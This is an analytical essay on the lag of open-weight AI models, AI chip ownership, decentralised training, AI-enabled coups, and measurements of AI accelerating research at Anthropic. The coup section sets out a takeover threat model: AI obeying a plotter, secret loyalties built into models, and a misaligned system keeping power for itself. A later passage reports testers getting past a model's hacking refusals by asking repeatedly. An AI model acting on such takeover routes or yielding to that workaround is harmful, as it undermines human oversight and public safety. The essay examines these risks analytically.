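Public tests may make open models' lag look shorter than it is. Epoch suspects that open-weight developers tune their models more aggressively to tests whose questions are public. *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong analysis, found that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two compared with private ones. It also notes that private tests can overstate the gap, because testers often run open models through outside hosting companies, and a badly configured host can make a good model look worse. The four-to-eight-month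 range in AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which draws on other organisations' data, seems about right.

As in the growth models, the value of a lead depends on how fast the leader is improving. Suppose that open models always match the leader after a fixed delay, and that "capability" is a single quantity that can double. This is an idealisation, since nobody has a unit for capability, and an 8-point lead on Epoch's index can't be converted into how many times as capable one model is as another.

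| Leader's capability doubles | Leader's advantage with a 4-month lag | With a 7-month lag |
|---|---|---|
| Every year | 1.26 times | 1.5 times |
| Every four months | 2 times | 3.4 times |
| Every month | 16 times | 128 times |

Open models improve as fast as the leader in every row, but the leader's advantage in the last row is enormous. If progress sped up from yearly to monthly doublings and open developers kept pace, Epoch would still report a four-month lag, even though the leader's advantage had grown. A steady lag is therefore reassuring only if AI research isn't accelerating sharply.

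Most users are held back more by their own slow adoption than by the lag between the leading models and open ones. A council that takes two years to approve new software could wait seven months for an open model and hardly notice. The wait matters much more to those competing directly with the leader, such as a rival laboratory or a bank under attack.

The leading open-weight models all came from companies, such as Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek, rather than from crowds of contributors. These companies chose to release their models and could stop releasing new ones. Meta released the parameters of Llama 2 but not those of Muse Spark, which it launched in April 2026. Alibaba has released many of its Qwen models, but offers Qwen 3.6 Plus only as a service, according to Epoch's data. DeepMind also became more restrictive with AlphaFold 3.

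Developers behind the leader may also depend on it, because they can train their models on a stronger model's answers, a technique called distillation. If distillation accounts for much of their catching up, the leader could slow them by no longer selling its best model.

### Who owns the chips and sees the best models

AI chips are less concentrated in individual sites than in individual companies. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates that the world had AI chips equivalent to about 15.7 million Nvidia H100 chips. One of the largest sites, Anthropic's in New Carlisle, Indiana, had the equivalent of about 300,000, or less than 2% of the total.

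But one company can own many sites. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned capital spending of about $725 billion in 2026, much of it on data centres. Individual sites are also growing quickly. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* lists Colossus, the data centre Elon Musk's xAI built in Memphis, at 350 megawatts. By September 2026 the largest operating site was xAI's Colossus 2, at about 946 megawatts.

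A company can own the chips without controlling the model that runs on them. Amazon built the New Carlisle site, and Anthropic uses it to train and run Claude. Amazon can't simply take the model, but Anthropic would struggle without the chips. Smaller organisations can also rent chips, but they compete with the largest companies for them, and the owner can raise the price or refuse to rent to them.

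Companies don't always sell their best models to everyone. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusually strong hacking skills, so that they could find and repair flaws in important software. One of these organisations was the Linux Foundation, which supports many open-source projects. Open-source maintainers could therefore benefit from one of the strongest models, but only because Anthropic chose to include them.

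Companies keep some models internal for a while. Outsiders can read OpenAI's 722 mathematics manuscripts but can't use the model that wrote them. OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 by August 2022 and released it in March 2023. Epoch's comparison leaves out this delay because it uses only models with enough public test results. If a company keeps a model to itself for three months and open developers match it six months after release, the open developers are nine months behind the company.

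### Training a model on volunteers' computers

A group that didn't want to depend on a company's generosity could try to train its own model. Volunteers have pooled their computers for other research since the 1990s, but training a language model is harder to divide among many computers.

Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare* describes how training normally works in a single data centre. The chips process a batch of text, adjust the model slightly to fit it better, and share the adjustment with one another over very fast cables before the next batch. They repeat this several times a second. A typical home connection uploads about 60 megabits a second. Epoch AI calculates that sharing one adjustment to a model with 671 billion parameters over such a connection would take about eight days. Training needs about 235,000 adjustments, so it would take about 5,000 years.

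Researchers have found several ways to send less data. In Google DeepMind's DiLoCo method, each computer trains its own copy of the model for up to 500 steps before sharing the combined change, which cuts traffic by up to 500-fold. Computers can also round each number from 32 bits to four, or send only the largest changes. The start-up Pluralis Research splits the model between machines, so no volunteer needs a computer that can hold all of it.

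These shortcuts make training less efficient. Going from one group of machines to eight with DiLoCo is like losing a third of the computing power, and Epoch roughly extrapolates that 10,000 groups would need six times as much computation as one data centre to get the same result. That is a large increase, but a crowd with enough idle computers could supply it.

The largest decentralised training runs are still small. Epoch estimates that such runs have used about a thousandth of the compute that went into xAI's Grok 4. In 2024, the company Prime Intellect organised the training of INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters. The contributors' machines worked separately for about 38 minutes at a time, then spent seven minutes synchronising. Most of the contributors were organisations with data-centre chips, rather than individuals using their own computers.

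Decentralised training projects have grown by a factor of about 20 a year since 2020, compared with five for frontier models. If both rates continued, the projects would catch up in about five and a half years, but Epoch doubts this will happen because they would run short of computers. The largest volunteer computing project so far, Folding@home, simulates how proteins move. At its peak, it had enough computing power to train a model on the scale of GPT-4 in 100 days. The Bitcoin network, whose members take part for money, uses about $30 billion of computer equipment. The same amount spent on AI chips could support a frontier-scale training run by the standards of late 2025. The four technology companies plan to spend about 24 times that amount in 2026.

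From these comparisons, Epoch concludes that networks could grow 30-fold to 3,000-fold, and that with longer training they could use 50 to 5,000 times as much compute. It says the present growth could last three to six years, but that seems too long, because at 20-fold a year even a 5,000-fold increase would take less than three years. If frontier training kept growing at its own rate, the largest crowd-trained model would by then still have used about a nineteenth as much compute as the largest company-trained model.

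Pluralis' *Decentralized Training Looms* is more optimistic. It argues that there is "no core technical blocker" to decentralised training, although internet connections are 100 to 1,000 times slower than the links inside a data centre. The company has a stake in the answer, but Epoch broadly agrees about the technology. Pluralis would still need to explain why people with large numbers of chips would lend them to a shared training run.

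Companies can use the same methods. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes training by volunteers over the internet from training by one large company across several of its own sites. Epoch has sketched a run that would use 10 gigawatts across a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart. The techniques that let volunteers combine their computers would also let a company use twelve data centres as one. Volunteers therefore gain no lasting advantage from these techniques, because richer rivals can copy them, as they can the free tools in *The Open Source Singularity*.

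### Whether a short lead could become lasting power

Rivals usually catch up with the company that has the best product. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that AI could be different, because a small group might use a temporary lead to take over a government. The AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025) begins with how people stage coups without AI.

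They need a lot of help. Soldiers, officials and engineers all have to cooperate, and enough of them may refuse. In August 1991 Soviet hardliners sent tanks into Moscow, but the troops never stormed the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days. AI could remove this protection in four steps:

1. AI becomes able to do the work of soldiers, officials and hackers, so a plotter needs fewer people.
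2. The AI obeys the plotter. A head of state or company might arrange this openly, or someone involved in training might build in a secret loyalty that later models inherit.
3. For a few months, the plotter's group is the only one with AI this strong, so nobody else can detect the plot or resist it.
4. After taking power, the group controls the police, the courts and the supply of chips, and prevents anyone from catching up.

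The fourth step makes the lead last. A ruler with a six-month lead may never be overtaken if they gain control of the chip supply before it ends.

Whether anyone could get that far depends partly on the size of their lead. If capability doubles yearly, a four-month lead makes the leader 1.26 times as capable, which is hardly enough to overpower a state. The leader's nearest rivals are usually other companies rather than the open developers. In spring 2026, the best models from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic were within about three points of one another on Epoch AI's index. The plot becomes much more plausible if capability doubles monthly and the leader conceals its progress.

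Narayanan and Kapoor's reasoning suggests another objection. In their follow-up essay, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they argue that AI does good or harm when people deploy it, and that many steps separate a more capable model from any effect on society. They say this would hold even if AI improved itself, because many of the limits on its power lie outside it. By this reasoning, a model that can plan a coup would still lack an army until generals had bought robots, tested them and come to trust them, which would give legislators years to require that the robots obey the law rather than one person.

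This is a good reply to the idea that a company could seize power from its data centre, which the authorities could cut off from the electricity grid. It is less reassuring about governments. If an army adopted AI at the usual slow pace and all of that AI obeyed the president, the president could attempt a coup without any lead over other AI developers. Rival companies and open-weight models would do little to prevent it. Slow adoption would help only if legislators used the time to guard against such a coup.

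Plotters might also lose control of the AI. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* points out that they would have to trust it to seize power for them and could not easily use people to keep it in check. A misaligned system, one with aims its makers didn't intend, might keep the power for itself. This risk should discourage a careful plotter, but it makes the attempt more dangerous for everyone else.

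Other countries are a further obstacle. The comments on the report include an exchange about whether someone who took over one country could end the international AI race. A large lead over foreign rivals might make this possible, but if the race were close, the new ruler would still have to compete and might keep power at home without extending it abroad.

### Openness against monopoly and misuse

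If exclusive access is the danger, publishing the strongest models seems the obvious remedy. According to AISI, open weights let an organisation keep its data on its own machines, adapt the model to a particular job, and rely on it for years without worrying that the developer will change or withdraw it. They also let researchers study how the model works. Open models are often cheaper, too. AISI estimates that one long run of its simulated attack costs about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

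The last figure is also a reason for concern, because criminals pay the same low price as hospitals. The developer of a closed model can watch for misuse, ban users and improve its safeguards. Once people have downloaded an open model, its developer can't do any of this for their copies. DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused AISI's hacking tasks, but the testers got round this by asking again a few times. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) raises the same concern about biological weapons, but AISI measured only hacking, so its results can't show how far open models trail in biology.

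The lag between closed and open models gives defenders time to use the best closed models to find and fix flaws before attackers have anything similar without safeguards. Publishing models sooner reduces the risk of monopoly but leaves defenders less time, so people who fear monopoly want a short lag and people who fear attackers want a long one.

The issue became more urgent in April 2026, when AISI found that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability since its testing began. In June, Andrew Strait, a senior AISI official, estimated that open models were perhaps five to seven months behind frontier models (Figueiredo, 2026, *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models*). A lag of four to seven months would have given defenders until between August and November to prepare. However, AISI warns that its results don't predict whether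 open models will repeat those jumps. Its simulated networks also have no active defenders, so they probably make attacks look easier than they are.

Cascio's case for openness relied on defenders outnumbering attackers. Having more defenders helps with finding flaws, since thousands of people can examine the same program, but it helps less with installing the repairs, which each hospital or water company has to do for itself. The slow adoption that Narayanan and Kapoor describe hurts defenders here, because an attacker needs only one organisation that hasn't updated its software.

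Developers have options between secrecy and full release. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want several independent groups to have access to the strongest systems, so that no single group can use them unchecked. This wouldn't require anyone to publish the parameters. Anthropic shared Mythos Preview in a similar way for cyber defence, but it chose the recipients itself. An AI company might leave out a legislature or court that wanted to check its power, so an outside body would be better placed to decide who gets access.

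Governments can enforce such arrangements most easily while training depends on large, visible data centres. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* calls concentrated compute an attractive lever for this reason, but Epoch AI notes that such rules cannot reach models small enough for volunteer networks to train. These networks are far behind, so regulation can still reach the strongest models for now.

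Governments could also help organisations that are slow to install security fixes do so faster. Defenders would then benefit more from whatever lag exists, without anyone having to keep a model secret for longer. Faster fixes would also help against an attacker who had stolen a closed model, whom no rule about open weights would stop.

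## Measurements of AI speeding up AI research

Whether Good's loop has started depends on how much each new AI model adds to the research behind the next one. Until autumn 2026, hardly anyone outside the AI laboratories had data on this. On 5 November METR, the nonprofit that measures time horizons, published findings from an eleven-week study of Anthropic's internal records. It concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that AI was probably the main reason. The same month, the technologist and novelist Ramez Naam calculated from OpenAI's figures that AI was 80% reliable for the company's researchers only on tasks of about 16 minutes. Both findings could be right, since unreliable AI can still save people a lot of time.

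### What METR found at Anthropic

METR's researchers worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October to produce *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). They saw test scores for unreleased models, figures on compute and staff numbers, and surveys of employees, and they interviewed about 15 people. Anthropic withheld a few things it considered too sensitive. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff. METR accepted no payment but used Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyse the data.

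The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which steady exponential progress appears as a straight line. METR found that the line had been 1.9 times as steep since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Anthropic's models had gained about as much on the index in one year as in the previous two.

METR's overall judgement is less precise than that interval. It thinks Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, but wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3. This uncertainty seems right, because the choice of method affects the estimate at least as much as the noise in the scores does. Bot Mutiny reports that METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 as it varied the analysis. When Anthropic fitted a trend to its own scores in April,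 it found that progress had become 1.86 times as fast if the trend changed at Claude Opus 4.5, but 4.28 times as fast if it changed one model later, at Opus 4.6.

The result also depends on models that the public can't use. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three of them, which finished training between July and October. Anthropic had published an estimate of 1.7 with its Haiku 5.5 model, and METR got a higher figure because it added scores from newer, unreleased models, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains. The blogger Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who looked only at public models could still argue that progress jumped once, at Claude Mythos, and otherwise kept the same pace. Outsiders who watch the public leaderboards would therefore learn of an acceleration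 months late.

It would also put open-weight models further behind on Anthropic's index, even if their lag in months stayed the same. The index had been rising by about 15 points a year before the change. A developer six months behind would trail by about 8 points at that pace and by 15 at 1.9 times that pace.

When METR included models from every developer, the acceleration shrank to 1.4. Bot Mutiny gives METR's two explanations, that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low or that other companies may tune their models more closely to the tests. Naam offers a third, that Anthropic started behind its rivals and spent much of the year catching up. Catching up is easier than leading because others have already shown what works. If this explains most of the difference, Anthropic's pace should slow now that it has few companies left to catch.

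METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It is confident that Anthropic's speedup didn't come from faster growth in its training compute. That removes the most obvious alternative explanation but leaves others. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. Their finding doesn't directly contradict METR's, because a company can spend more on experiments, data and salaries without its training compute growing any faster.

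The timing also casts some doubt on the 80% figure. Benjamin Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculated that AI was making researchers more productive, but probably not by enough to explain Mythos. METR agrees that other causes probably played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began, but claims that AI has since become the main cause. That could be true, but it means that something else started the acceleration and AI then sustained it, which is more complicated than AI starting a feedback loop by itself.

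Readers can't check most of this. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR admits that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal. Its researchers did not all agree, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the cuts in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risks. If he is right, the removed pages contain what an open project would need to keep up. His argument is reasonable for a company worried about a race, but a company trying to protect its lead would also make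 it.

### Why staff estimates run so high

Anthropic's employees describe a much bigger change than METR does. In informal October polls, users of the company's most capable internal model said on average that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That was double what staff had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Infobae reports that METR considered these answers very weak evidence, because people put little effort into them and because a company doesn't speed up as much as its individual employees do.

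AI can speed up some tasks twelvefold while speeding up the whole project only twofold. Suppose AI does 55% of the work on a project 12 times as fast, and the other 45%, such as waiting for experiments to finish, gets no faster. The project then takes about half as long. Even if AI did its 55% instantly, the project would be only 2.2 times as fast as before, so nearly all further gains would have to come from speeding up the other 45%.

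In March, Anthropic surveyed 130 employees about Mythos Preview, and the median answer was a fourfold gain in output. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, by the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, tries to define what that would mean. On the most straightforward reading, having AI would be as useful to Anthropic as having technical staff who worked four times as fast without it, in meetings and thinking as well as coding. Redwood Research thinks a gain that large is very unlikely.

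People can honestly report four times the output without having produced four times the value. An engineer who used to draw two charts for a meeting may now ask Claude for ten, and most of the extra eight will add little. The same problem applies to code. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's developers were producing eight times as much code in the second quarter of 2026 as before they had coding agents, and that the company calls this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain".

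Researchers can measure how much AI speeds up developers by randomly choosing which tasks they may use it on and forbidding it on the rest. METR (2026) tried this and found that developers who are used to AI don't want to work without it. One compared it to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber, and said that this affected which tasks to put into the study. If developers hold back the tasks they can't face doing without AI, the study loses the cases where AI helps most and underestimates the speedup. METR has considered shorter, more intensive experiments with higher pay. Surveys probably overestimate the speedup, so the true figure is likely to lie between the survey and experimental estimates, which are far apart.

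In a review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) found that the company had counted a missing survey answer as a "no", and recommended a larger sample and finer answer choices. Its more important criticism was that Anthropic's argument overlooked how much AI might speed up research before it could do all of it. If a company asks only whether Claude can replace a researcher, the answer could remain "no" even as its pace of research doubles.

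### The laboratories' own measures

Anthropic treats AI doubling the pace of its research as a threshold. In its public risk report for August, the company wrote that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Markus Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), a private version of the report gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that the overall speed-up might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of the company's leading indicators implied a speed-up by a factor of 1.97.

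Describing 1.97 as "less than two" is accurate but unhelpful. METR said that the public report understated the acceleration overall, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but thought those models might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold already. After the November report, Ajeya Cotra of METR went further and said that Anthropic seemed to have passed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its safety policy.

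Some of the disagreement is about what has to double. Anthropic's August statement was about the speed-up that AI causes, whereas METR's estimate of 1.9 covers the whole acceleration, whatever its cause. If AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone makes Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast as it was, which is still less than double. METR's range of 1.3 to 3 is far too wide to tell 1.7 from 2. The documents released with Anthropic's models also show that the official figure has been changing quickly. Zvi notes that the one for Opus 5.5, in September, put the speed-up at 1.5 or more, about six weeks before METR's report. A company that waits for clear proof of a doubling may get it well after the doubling has happened.

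Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, published in September, measures the share of the company's AI research and development that Claude "leads", meaning that Claude does the work itself under human supervision. The share rose from less than 1% in February to 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so bias in the models could affect the result.

The index is weak evidence about speed. If the 26% is a share of working time, and Claude did all of it instantly while the rest took as long as before, research would be only 1.35 times as fast. A twofold speed-up would have to come mostly from work that people still lead with Claude's help. This fits the account Anthropic's staff gave METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people, although METR saw some signs that fully autonomous work will soon matter more.

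Todd extrapolates from Anthropic's figures that Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation by the end of that year. The growth-spurt models of Cunningham and his colleagues are a reason to doubt this. Anthropic has presumably handed over the easiest quarter of the work first, and nobody knows whether Claude can do the rest.

In September, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can complete, under human direction, well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities. Help Net Security (2026), in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, reported that over half of the successful agent tasks of four to eight hours had needed human intervention. OpenAI's claim describes what the system can do, not how much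 it speeds up the company's research. The company's next goal is an AI researcher by March 2028, and it says it is "making strong progress", according to The Indian Express.

### Benchmark tasks and real ones

The same OpenAI announcement contained the best evidence for the sceptics, which was AI's monthly success rate on research tasks of different lengths inside the company from January to July. In September, Naam read those figures as showing no real improvement. Google DeepMind then published a similar chart for a single period with its Gemini 4 Argon model, and in November OpenAI extended its series and revised its method.

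In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam uses these charts to estimate the length of task at which AI succeeds 80% of the time, which is about nine minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI. His OpenAI figure is higher than the company's own because he adjusts for researchers giving the AI ambiguous or impossible tasks and for faults in its tools. On METR's test tasks, Mythos Preview had already reached about four hours at the same success rate. Naam also estimates newer models' expected horizons from their scores on the capabilities index, which has risen about five points with each doubling of the horizon. These estimates are too long by a factor of 33 for OpenAI's real tasks and 41 for Google's.

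Part of the gap arises because METR times its tasks on people who are generally skilled but may be new to the problem. An expert who knows the program well can be up to ten times as fast, so a "four-hour" test task might take such an expert 24 minutes. Real tasks inside OpenAI have presumably been measured against people who know the work. If the full factor of ten applied, Naam's gaps would shrink from 33 and 41 to about 3 and 4.

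Test tasks are also more clearly defined than real research work. A benchmark needs tasks that a computer can mark as right or wrong, so its designers have to describe each one completely and supply everything needed to solve it. A researcher's request may depend on an earlier conversation, and the researcher may decide only after seeing the result that it wasn't what they wanted.

Flawed requests do more damage to an 80% horizon than one might expect. Take an AI that completes four-hour tasks 80% of the time, and suppose its chance of success falls by the same proportion with every extra minute. Now suppose that some share of real requests, long or short, are so confused that nobody could complete them:

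| Share of impossible requests | Longest task at 80% success | Longest task at 50% success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 hours | 12.4 hours |
| 10% | 2.1 hours | 10.5 hours |
| 15% | 65 minutes | 9.5 hours |
| 19% | 13 minutes | 8.6 hours |
| 20% | 0 minutes | 8.4 hours |

The AI is equally capable in every row. Its 80% horizon falls so sharply because impossible requests use up nearly all of the failures the measure allows. Naam has tried to correct for this, and he says the remaining uncertainty doesn't change his overall conclusions much. But the figure can fall from 65 minutes to 13 when the share of impossible requests rises by four percentage points. That makes it a weak basis for conclusions, and a comparison at 50% success would be more reliable.

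Naam's stronger argument is that real-work horizons are growing much more slowly than benchmark horizons. At OpenAI, the 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than METR's trend or *AI 2027*, a well-known 2025 scenario of rapid takeoff, would predict, so the gap is widening. The growth rate matters because, as Naam recognises, a 33-fold gap is only about five doublings. If real-work horizons doubled every four months, as benchmark horizons roughly have, they would reach today's benchmark figure in under two years.

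Four months is a short period, and the mix of tasks may have changed. As models improve, researchers give them harder and vaguer tasks, some of which take a person no longer than the old ones. The success rate at a given task length could then stay flat while the AI did more of the useful work. But researchers may also withhold tasks they expect AI to fail, in which case the real horizon is even shorter than Naam thinks. OpenAI could control for changes in the mix by giving each new model the same sample of old requests.

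AI can speed up research substantially even if its horizon is short. Suppose a researcher has ten tasks that would each take four hours by hand, and AI succeeds at only three of them. Writing each request and checking the result takes 20 minutes. The researcher spends 3 hours 20 minutes on requests and checks and 28 hours doing the seven failed tasks by hand, a little over 31 hours instead of 40. The tasks are far beyond the AI's 80% horizon, but using it still saves more than a day's work. Naam's figures are therefore good evidence against the idea that AI can be left to do research alone for days, but weaker evidence against METR's finding, which is mostly about AI helping people.

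Checking takes this little effort only when a researcher can recognise a good result quickly. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) studied work where that is hard. They gave AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. A further run on one of the papers with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had much the same outcome.

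Two papers are a very small sample, and authors who have already answered a question themselves may judge other answers harshly. Both companies have also released stronger models since. Still, the results match the pattern Demirer and his colleagues found among ordinary programmers, where AI increased the amount of code much more than the number of finished products. Writing the code for an experiment is a well-specified task once somebody has decided what the experiment should be. METR's estimate of a doubling applies to well-specified tasks, and METR is less sure how well it applies to other tasks.

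### Three meanings of self-improvement

Someone who says that recursive self-improvement has begun could mean that AI does much of the work in AI research, that AI has made the research faster, or, as in Good's loop, that the faster research produces AI that speeds it up further.

The evidence that AI does much of the research work at Anthropic and OpenAI is strong. Anthropic's index and code counts and OpenAI's task records all come from the companies themselves, but they are consistent with one another and with what Kirgis and his colleagues observed from outside. AI writes most of the code and runs a growing share of the experiments at these companies, while people choose the questions and reject many of the answers.

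It is also probable that AI is speeding up research at Anthropic, though the speedup could be anything from slight to more than double. Nobody has shown the same for the other laboratories. OpenAI publishes better data on individual tasks than Anthropic does, but it hasn't let an outsider work out its overall pace from internal scores, as Anthropic let METR do.

METR's main measurement can't show whether the speed-up reinforces itself, because it compares only one slope before October 2025 with one slope after. A single large improvement in tools would make the line steeper once, while a self-reinforcing loop would keep making it steeper, but the two look alike in a year of scores from a handful of models. METR does mention evidence that some growth rates have risen again recently, and lists it among the reasons why its estimate might be too low.

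Cunningham and his colleagues asked whether progress would keep accelerating if a company stopped adding chips and staff. Anthropic is still adding both, which makes the question harder to answer. METR found that growth in training compute didn't speed up, not that it stopped, so the company's progress may still depend on buying more chips every year.

A rough calculation from the staff polls leaves open whether AI research has reached a self-sustaining loop. Cunningham and his colleagues put the threshold for such a loop at 15% more research effort per index point, or about 7% on a more generous estimate of the returns to research. Anthropic's staff say that their productivity doubled between Mythos 5 and the latest internal model. If that took four months, the index would have risen by about 10 points at the recent pace, so productivity would have grown by about 7% per point. Even if every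 employee's estimate were accurate and applied to the whole company, that gain would only just meet the lower threshold and would fall well short of the higher one. METR gives good reasons to think that the true gain is much smaller.

However, METR found no sign of a serious bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data that would stop progress within the next 12 months. It isn't confident about this, having changed its mind several times as it received more detailed information. Anthropic removed the analysis from the public version. A loop too weak to sustain itself today could become strong enough if AI took over choosing experiments as well as coding, and METR saw nothing that rules this out.

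Better evidence would be the same measurement repeated every few months and published alongside the growth in staff and chips. METR may soon be able to produce it. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that, under a separate arrangement, the six have Anthropic laptops, office space and roughly the same access as the company's own risk teams. Anthropic can't block what they publish and can ask them to remove only certain kinds of information, including details of model architecture. Those details may include some of what is making Anthropic's research faster.

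## How forecasts of both kinds have fared

METR's study of Anthropic led several forecasters to bring their dates forward in November 2026, some to 2027. Both camps have a record of earlier forecasts that can help readers decide whether to believe the new dates. Good expected an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, and people have been predicting the triumph of networks and crowds for nearly as long.

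For a planner, a forecast is useful if it passes four tests:

1. It gives a date or a probability.
2. People who disagree about it now could later agree on whether it came true.
3. It is more accurate than simply extending a trend.
4. Somebody would act differently if they believed it.

*The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) similarly requires that a prediction at least narrow down what people should expect to see.

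Even people close to the industry find forecasting hard. The State of AI Report, an annual review, has graded 69 of its own twelve-month forecasts from 2018 to 2025. It counted 33 (48%) as right, 13 as partly right and 23 as wrong. That percentage means little without knowing how hard the predictions were, because a forecaster could score much higher by predicting only obvious things.

### Vinge's window and Kurzweil's dates

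In 1993, Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He gave a range of years because the writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years. In his abstract, Vinge wrote more boldly that people would have the means to create it within thirty years, or by 2023.

Vinge's window has four years left, so nobody can call his forecast wrong yet, but it may be hard to judge even in 2031. One of his routes to superhuman intelligence is a computer interface so intimate that its users count as superhumanly intelligent. He also thought that somebody with a PhD and a good workstation could probably get full marks on any written intelligence test of the time, so on a generous reading the event had happened before the window opened.

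Kurzweil gave far more detail, listing predictions for 2009, 2019 and later years in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999). Armstrong's *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013) split the 2009 list into 172 statements and asked nine volunteers to grade them. They judged 42% true or weakly true and 46% false or weakly false. A second group of volunteers was harsher, at 30% and 57%. Kurzweil had given himself 102 out of 108 on one count and 127 out of 147 on another, which included twelve predictions that were a year or two out among the successes. Luu's *Futurist predictions* quotes an article that calls the second score a "stunning 86% accuracy rate".

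Part of the difference comes from how people count. If one prediction fails and three others depended on it, Kurzweil might count one failure and a volunteer four. Some predictions were also much easier than others. Kurzweil expected intelligent roads for long-distance travel but thought local roads would still be mostly conventional, and one volunteer marked the first claim false and the second true. Armstrong considered even 30% much better than chance. But nobody makes predictions at random, so a fairer comparison would be with a well-informed person in 1999 who expected ten more years of faster computers and not much else. No one has made that comparison, so Kurzweil hasn't passed the third test.

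He did worse over twenty years. Thirty-four volunteers graded 105 of his statements about 2019, and Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* reports that 52% of the verdicts were "false" and 15% "weakly false". Only 24% were true or weakly true. Many of the failures were about virtual reality, such as phone calls with three-dimensional images so convincing that the caller would seem to be in the room. He also expected most meetings and most teaching to happen remotely, which didn't come true until 2020, when a pandemic kept people at home. The technology had been ready for years, but people hadn't wanted to use it that way.

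A reader of Armstrong's assessment noticed that Kurzweil was better at predicting software than hardware or biology. His predictions for 2019 about speech recognition and machine translation came true just in time, but manufacturers still made computer chips from silicon, not the carbon nanotubes he had predicted. He expects AI to match human intelligence in 2029, which is mostly a prediction about software, and the singularity in 2045, which in his version also requires people to merge with their machines. His record therefore supports the first date more than the second. Journalists sometimes confuse the two dates in headlines, and the article that Luu quotes gives 2029 as Kurzweil's date for the singularity itself.

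If AI does match people in 2029, that success will matter more than all the failed predictions about telephones, yet it would barely change the percentage of correct predictions. But Kurzweil can't dismiss errors of a few years. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism*, he says he began studying the pace of technology because businesses so often build what they intended but release it at the wrong time.

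### Grading *AI 2027*

The scenario *AI 2027* is easier to grade because many of its predictions are numerical. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026) concludes that progress on the measurable quantities was about 65% of the predicted pace. A longer version gives 58% to 66%, depending on how the categories are combined. Treating every prediction separately gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, but the AI Futures Project considers this a worse guide.

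In the scenario, AI goes from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027, starting 21 months after publication. At 65% of the pace, those 21 months become 32, so the takeoff would begin around December 2027 and end around May 2029. Before allowing for AI's help with research, the authors expected progress to take longer still, because they thought companies would add chips and staff more slowly.

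The AI Futures Project deserves credit for publishing an unflattering grade. It also conceded that it had overestimated how much AI was speeding up work in early 2025, before a METR experiment found that AI tools were slowing some programmers down. The grading doesn't show whether the scenario was more accurate than extrapolating a simple trend. A forecast of half the scenario's pace would have been closer.

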